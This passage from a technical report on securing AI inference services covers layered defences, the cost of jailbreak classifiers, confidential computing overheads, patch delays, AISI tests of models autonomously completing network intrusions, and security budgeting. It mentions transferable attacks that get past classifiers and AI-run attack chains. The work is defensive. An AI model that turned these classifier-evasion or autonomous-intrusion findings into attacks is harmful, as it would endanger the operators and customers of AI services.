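Malicious code inside a gateway runs with the gateway's rights, so it could read the provider keys, bypass the role checks and quotas, and falsify the logs. A second gateway does not help if the operator installs the same release on both. The attacker does not have to send a request to any of the company's interfaces, so stricter checks on those interfaces would not prevent the break-in.

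This kind of attack also complicates the usual advice to install updates quickly. An operator who installs each release at once gets security fixes early but may also install a malicious version before anyone notices it, whereas waiting a week for routine updates gives others time to find a problem. When an update fixes a flaw that attackers already use, as with LiteLLM's connection test, waiting is probably the greater risk.

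Egress control could still stop an attacker from sending out the stolen keys. The operator would have to enforce it on separate equipment or through the cloud provider, because code running inside the gateway could change a rule that the gateway applies.

### Choosing layers that fail for different reasons

For any two layers, an operator can look for a single fault that would defeat both.

| Pair of layers | What could defeat both | A more independent second layer |
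|---|---|---|
| Two classifiers built on one model | Wording that the model misjudges | A rule outside the model that limits tool calls |
| An input classifier and a transcript classifier | Misleading text in the request | An output classifier that reads only the reply |
| Two engines with copied network code | One kind of malicious message | A network rule that blocks the port |
| A role check and a quota in one gateway | A malicious release of the gateway | A spending limit that the model provider enforces |
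| An address list and a login on the service that edits it | A way around the login | Egress rules that the service cannot change |

Using different code in each layer helps most against software flaws. It helps less against misleading text, because separately developed models can share weaknesses. In the STACK experiment, a third of the attacks against Gemma 2 succeeded with texts prepared against Qwen3 classifiers, although different companies had developed the two models. A better second layer against misleading text uses information that the attacker cannot write, such as the user's permissions or the destination of a request.

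Layers can also be more independent when different organisations run them. If an attacker takes over a company's gateway and steals a provider key, a spending limit at the provider still works, because the gateway does not control it. But the two organisations have to agree on who checks what to avoid gaps, such as the cache leak that a shared gateway key can cause.

The operator can withhold feedback from attackers by making all refusals look the same, while still recording the actual reason for each one in an internal log. The log can then reveal a staged attack, because an attacker who has learned to get past one layer will produce a series of refusals from the next, which honest users rarely do.

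No set of filters removes every common cause of failure, so at least one layer should limit what an attacker can do after getting in. For example, if Hugging Face had stored its 136 production keys separately, each with its own permissions, reading one object would have exposed only one key.

An operator can test these inner layers by assuming that the outer ones have failed. The tester starts with a valid low-privilege key, or with the ability to run code in the container that loads models, and tries to reach the provider keys and other customers' data. A test that starts outside and stops at the first layer that blocks it doesn't test the layers behind it.

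## What separate defences cost

Engineers need time to add and test each layer of defence. The layers also slow replies, use more computing power and cause some honest customers' requests to fail. While developers prepare a patch, the operator must either accept the risk or switch something off.

### How the work grows with the number of interfaces

Suppose, for illustration, that each interface needs 10 days of upkeep a year and each pair of interfaces needs 2 days of testing for combined attacks. With n interfaces there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the yearly work in days is:

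10n + 2 × n(n − 1)/2 = n² + 9n

| Interfaces | Upkeep | Pairs | Testing pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 days | 10 | 20 days | 70 days |
| 8 | 80 days | 28 | 56 days | 136 days |
| 12 | 120 days | 66 | 132 days | 252 days |

Going from five interfaces to eight raises their number by 60 per cent but the work by 94 per cent. A ninth would take another 26 days, because the operator has to test it against the eight already there.

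The operator can skip testing a pair of interfaces if a boundary stops anything useful from passing between them. The two interfaces must have no network path between them and share no credentials or stored data, and neither can reveal anything that would help an attacker at the other. If such a boundary divides eight interfaces into two groups of four, only 12 pairs need testing and the total falls from 136 days to 104. Even if testing the boundary takes 5 days, the operator saves 27.

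A firewall alone may not be enough. The Fun-tuning attack needed no network connection between the fine-tuning endpoint and the victim's assistant, because the attacker carried the finished text from one to the other.

Testing interfaces in pairs can also miss an attack that needs results from two interfaces before it can use a third. Eight interfaces form 56 groups of three, and testing them all at 2 days each would take another 112 days. An operator would have to use an attack graph to choose which groups to test.

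### What classifiers cost in computation and refusals

Anthropic has published figures for two generations of its classifiers against jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested one classifier for prompts and another for replies, both trained to block information about chemical weapons. In automated tests, the guarded model refused more than 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 per cent without the classifiers. The classifiers increased the compute used for inference by 23.7 per cent and the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

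In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced the extra computation by checking most traffic with only a probe, which adds almost none because it reuses the model's own computations. The probe sends about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to a larger classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. The table compares this system with three alternatives they also tested.

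| System | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Production requests refused | Serious jailbreaks found per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 1.9 |
| One classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 150% | 0.038% | 0.9 |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.9 |
| Probe first, larger classifier if needed | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.5 |

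If the older design still added 23.7 per cent to inference, the newest one would add about 0.8 per cent. This conversion is rough because the models behind the classifiers have changed.

The improvement in refusals is smaller than it appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent from 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073 per cent of requests. The newest system also refused slightly more than the two intermediate ones. These rates count every refusal, including correct ones, so the share of honest requests refused may be lower. On a service with 10 million requests a day, 0.05 per cent would mean 5,000 refusals a day.

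The newest system's figure in the last column is also uncertain, because it is based on a single serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts. Besides using less compute, the probe makes a better second layer alongside a separate classifier than another classifier of the same kind would. Its scores agreed less closely with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other.

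A company that rents a model through an API can't add such a probe unless the provider gives it access to the model's internal activity. Otherwise, it would have to run its own classifiers on the text, at a cost closer to that of the other designs. If it used a different classifier for each type of risk, the computing costs and the refusals would add up.

### Confidential computing on GPUs

*Confidential computing* uses hardware to encrypt a program's data while the program runs, so that the machine's owner and other tenants cannot read it. On a GPU server, it protects prompts, cached results and model weights. Estimates of the slowdown it causes range from about 1 to about 40 per cent, depending mainly on the software and how often the server loads a different model.

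Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared confidential and normal mode on the same machine with eight B200 GPUs. Confidential mode reduced throughput (the amount of text the server processes in a given time) by 1 to 3 per cent with well-tuned software and by 30 to 40 per cent with unmodified software. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which may have a commercial interest in a low figure, but they explain in detail where the slowdown comes from.

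Much of the slowdown in confidential mode comes from the instructions the CPU sends to the GPU. These travel over an encrypted channel, and each takes at least 12 microseconds longer. In a test program that sent about 181 instructions per step, each step took 2.6 milliseconds in normal mode and 6.4 in confidential mode. When Asad and Grunseid combined the instructions into one package, the times fell to 2.5 and 2.6 milliseconds. Encrypting traffic between GPUs is harder to avoid, and it slowed training on eight GPUs by 10 to 13 per cent.

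*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested two models on an older GPU. Confidential mode reduced their throughput by about 15 and 17 per cent compared with normal mode. The paper reports gaps of 17.7 and 21.1 per cent because it calculates them as a share of the lower, confidential figure. In confidential mode, the larger model also reached its maximum throughput with about 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40, so an operator who tested only a lightly loaded server would underestimate the extra capacity needed.

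*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) examines a server that repeatedly swaps one model for another. Throughput was 45 to 70 per cent higher in normal mode than in confidential mode, so confidential mode lost about 31 to 41 per cent. Each swap requires the server to encrypt and decrypt a whole model.

| Test | Throughput lost in confidential mode | Other effects |
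|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid: B200, tuned software | 1–3% | Start-up time not measured |
| Asad and Grunseid: B200, unmodified software | 30–40% | Most of this loss is avoidable |
| Wang and colleagues: one H100, two models | 15% and 17% | First word arrives 22% and 28% later |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues: one H100, swapping models | 31–41% | Less use of the GPU's capacity |

Paying for confidential computing does not remove the need for checks at each interface. Confidential computing keeps outsiders from reading a program's memory, but the program still has to read the data. An attacker who takes over an inference server through its API is inside the protected area and can read what the server reads.

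### Sandboxes and other isolation

The delay a sandbox adds depends largely on how often the system starts a new one. Suppose a sandbox takes two seconds to start. An operator who uses it to load a new model once a week will hardly notice the delay. If an assistant starts one for every tool call, a call that used to take half a second takes two and a half seconds.

The operator could keep one sandbox open for a whole conversation, but then code from one call could affect the next. Starting a confidential machine for each customer adds a similar overhead. Asad and Grunseid's figure of 1 to 3 per cent does not include start-up or the check that proves which software the machine is running.

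Other forms of separation also have drawbacks. Separate caches delay a customer's first reply, and CaMeL's policies roughly halved the number of banking tasks it completed.

### Waiting for patches

An operator has to wait for its supplier to release a fix, however many engineers it hires. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerabilities Found in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server*, Wiz reported the Triton chain on 15 May 2025. NVIDIA acknowledged it the next day and released a patch on 4 August, 81 days after the report. During that time, operators depended on nobody else finding the same flaws.

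*Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) describes two more recent cases in llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models on one's own machines. The more serious flaw, in an optional component that spreads a model over several machines, lets anyone who can reach the component's port crash the server or run code on it. The other lets an attacker hang the server and exhaust its memory.

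The table below lists these flaws with others from earlier sections that developers fixed in 2026. A dash means the accounts of the flaw give no date.

| Flaw | Fix released | Time from report to fix | Made public | First known attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon AgentCore: DNS lookups leave the sandbox | 15 April | 226 days | March | – |
| Ollama: stolen memory in a model file | 25 February | – | More than two months after the fix | – |
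| Starlette: unvalidated Host header | 21 May | At least 82 days | By 1 June | Disputed |
| LiteLLM: connection test starts programs | Version 1.83.7 | – | April | By 8 June, about 6 to 10 weeks after publication |
| llama.cpp: server hangs | 21 November | – | Late November | – |
| llama.cpp: write outside permitted memory | 24 November | – | 26 November | None reported by 27 November |

The date for LiteLLM is the day the US agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, so attacks must have begun earlier. Help Net Security reports that CISA gave federal agencies until 22 June to deal with the flaw, and that it was the second in LiteLLM in a month that attackers had used after publication. The absence of attacks on llama.cpp means little, because only one day had passed since the disclosure.

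A table of release dates also leaves out flaws that developers decide not to fix, such as the one in vLLM's older V0 engine.

Even patches released promptly take time to install. An operator who upgraded LiteLLM only as far as each disclosure required could have had to install versions 1.83.7, 1.83.9, 1.83.14 and 1.84.0 one after another. If each of eight components needed four urgent upgrades a year, and each upgrade took a day to test and install, patching would take 32 of the 80 days set aside for upkeep.

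In December 2026, the UK's NCSC advised organisations to find and address vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. To meet this target when no patch exists, an operator needs a quick way to block the affected function until one arrives.

### What a long attack costs the attacker

An attack chain with many steps used to take a lot of skilled labour because a person had to carry out each step. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how much of this work AI models can do alone. Its simulation "The Last Ones" is a corporate network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

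Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May 2026 a newer version finished in 6 of 10. By August, the best models were finishing in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, according to UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment with AISI's US counterpart. Kimi K3, a model whose developer planned to let anyone download it, finished once in 10 attempts.

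These results imply that the attacker rarely fails at any individual step. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, finishing 3 times in 10 would require a success rate of 96.3 per cent per step, because 0.963³² is about 0.3. Finishing 6 times in 10 would require 98.4 per cent. A defender who added one more step of the same difficulty would reduce the attacker's chance only from 60 to 59 per cent. Adding a step therefore helps the defender little unless it is much harder than the others.

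#### The price of an attempt

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a full-length attempt, successful or not, costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Anyone can download the last two models. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 but stalled at about step 11, without completing the attack. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model.

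AISI designed Zero Energy, a harder test network, with stronger security and did not deliberately build in a route for an attacker to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median successful run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours with the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* adds that the newer model succeeded in all 12 runs and the earlier one in all 11 that it completed.

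The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had spent five months building the network and expected no model released in 2026 to defeat it.

#### What the simulations leave out

"The Last Ones" has no defenders or defensive software, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI also designed the network to contain a working attack route and gave the models their initial access. Real attackers have to gain access first, and may not find a complete route.

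Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no people or AI systems responding to alerts. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small, had no real users or cloud identity service, and lacked software updates from September 2026 onwards. A configuration error let the models reach internal services without first taking over an outer machine, though they had no login details.

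In both tests, the leading models ran without the safeguards of their public versions. Both tests also simulated ordinary company networks, so they do not show how well a model could combine an inference API with a fine-tuning endpoint or a tool connector.

Active defenders could make a large difference. Alias Robotics' press release *Operating cyber defense at AI speed* (2026) claims that attackers' success rate fell from 100 per cent to zero when the company's AI system defended the network. The company sells such systems and doesn't give the number of trials, so the result is more a reason to test defended networks than a reliable estimate of how much active defence helps.

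The tests do support a limited conclusion about spending. Controls that block a step or alert someone who can respond are worth more than controls that only add work, because an operator should no longer count on an attacker giving up when an attack chain is long or tedious.

### Merging controls in one gateway

An operator can save labour by using one gateway to check identities and permissions for every interface. Suppose that defending eight interfaces separately takes 136 days of work a year. A gateway that needs 15 days of upkeep a year but saves 4 days on each interface would reduce the total to 119 days.

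Whether this increases the risk depends on what lies behind the interfaces. Suppose that each control has a 5 per cent chance of failing in a year, that separate controls fail independently, and that an attacker exploits every failure.

| Situation | Eight separate controls | One gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Each interface leads to different data: chance of losing some data | 34% | 5% |
| Each interface leads to different data: chance of losing everything | Almost zero | 5% |
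| Every interface leads to the same keys: chance of losing the keys | 34% | 5% |
| An attack needs two particular interfaces: chance of success | 0.25% | 5% |

Merging the defences helps if all the interfaces lead to the same keys, because the operator can then maintain one control well instead of eight that could each fail. But merging makes an attack that needs two particular interfaces 20 times as likely to succeed, since one failure opens both. It also replaces frequent small losses with a rare total loss, which a company may not survive even if the average loss is the same.

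The 5 per cent figure may also be too low for a gateway, because a gateway contains more code than a simple login check and holds credentials that attract attackers. A sensible compromise is to move routine work, such as identifying customers and collecting logs, into the gateway and keep a few important limits, such as spending caps and outgoing network rules, outside it.

### Removing interfaces

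In the labour model, removing one of eight interfaces saves 24 days of work a year, 10 on upkeep and 14 on testing it against the other seven. It also removes every attack route that needs that interface, including routes through flaws nobody has found.

Some defences disrupt customers' work far more than others. Operators who could not upgrade LiteLLM were advised to block its two connection-test functions, and an administrator can manage for a while without testing connections. Faisal notes that the developers of llama.cpp had already called its flawed component "fragile and insecure". Anyone who runs a model on a single machine can easily do without that component, but a team that needs several machines to hold a large model would have to find other software.

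Closing a fine-tuning endpoint is harder on customers, who may have built products around their tuned models. Some might move to their own servers and manage them less carefully than the provider did, so their risk could rise even though the provider's would fall.

An operator can often limit an interface instead of removing it. The NCSC recommends blocking internet access to services that do not need it, which leaves them available inside the company. An operator could also leave a function off until a customer asks for it, so most accounts never expose it.

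### Testing the case for spending where routes meet

In the earlier six-flaw system, all three attack routes passed through F5, the process that held the provider keys, so money spent securing F5 protects against all three. The Gordon–Loeb model, a 2002 economic model, can be used to test whether this is the best use of a budget.

*A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) explains the original model. Let p be the chance of an attack, v the chance that the attack succeeds with existing protection, and ℓ the resulting loss. The expected loss is then v × p × ℓ. Spending an amount z on security lowers the attack's chance of success from v to S(z, v), so the net benefit is:

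(v − S(z, v)) × p × ℓ − z

Each further dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. The best amount to spend is the one at which another dollar would prevent exactly one dollar of expected loss. For the two kinds of breach probability function S that Gordon and Loeb considered, this amount never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the loss expected without the spending.

For example, suppose the chance of an attack is 50 per cent, the chance that it succeeds is 40 per cent and the loss would be $5 million. The expected loss is $1 million. Suppose also that spending z dollars on defence divides this expected loss by 1 + z/250,000. Spending $250,000 halves it to $500,000, for a total cost of $750,000. Spending $500,000 reduces it to about $333,000 but raises the total to about $833,000. The total is lowest when spending is $250,000, or 25 per cent of the original expected loss.

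#### One shared control or three separate ones

Now suppose the $1 million comes equally from three routes that share one step. The operator can spend the $250,000 on the shared step or divide it equally among separate controls on the three routes.

| Where the operator spends $250,000 | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|
| On the shared step | $500,000 |
| Equally on the three routes | $750,000 |
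| On the shared step, if protection there costs three times as much | $750,000 |

Protecting the shared step is the better choice unless it costs more than three times as much as protecting a single route. With more routes, the operator could justify paying a higher multiple. The rule to spend first where routes meet works well in this example, but it depends on the price of the shared control as well as its position.

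This calculation extends the original model, which covers a single asset and has no attack routes. *'Context, Content, Process' Approach to Align Information Security Investments* (2015) points out that the model also ignores network effects and information about attacks, and treats all decisions and results as simultaneous. Gordon and Loeb's model can therefore help an operator decide how much to spend, but the operator needs an attack graph to decide where to spend it.

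#### What the critics dispute

Researchers disagree about how general the 37 per cent limit is. According to *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024), Baryshnikov proved in 2012 that it holds in a fully general form of the model. *SECAdvisor* (2023), which describes a planning tool based on the model, cites a published counterexample. Both results can be correct if they rest on different assumptions about how spending reduces the chance of a breach. An operator rarely knows how spending affects that chance, and *SECAdvisor* notes that the model's numbers are difficult to estimate for a real company.

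A stronger objection is that the attacker in the original model does not react to the defender's spending. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who also weighs costs against gains. Against such an attacker, the spending recommended by the original model is often too low, and a defender may do best to spend as much as the entire potential loss. The best amount can also jump from nothing to a very large sum as the system's initial weakness changes.

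The case against dividing a small budget among the routes is stronger if attackers react to defences, because they can switch to another route when one becomes harder. But a weak control at the step the routes share may also achieve little against such attackers. The operator has to make the attack unprofitable at that step, and if a successful run costs $168, as it did against a simulated network, many more targets could be worth attacking.

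The original model also leaves out losses to other people. A provider that leaks its customers' prompts may pay for only part of the damage. In a later version by Gordon and colleagues, counting such losses raises the best level of spending by at most 37 per cent of the expected value of those losses. If the customers' expected loss were $2 million, this could justify up to about $740,000 in extra spending, but the provider has little financial reason to spend it unless contracts or laws make it responsible for the loss.

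Finally, the numbers can go out of date quickly. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (Percia David, Mermoud and Gilliard, 2021) extends the model over several periods and shows that a new technology could lower the best level of spending. Cheaper automated defence might lower it, while cheaper automated attacks would tend to raise it. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organisations to treat risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as outdated, according to Engadget. An operator who based a security budget on such an analysis would need to re-estimate the chance of an attack before deciding whether the shared step still has enough protection.
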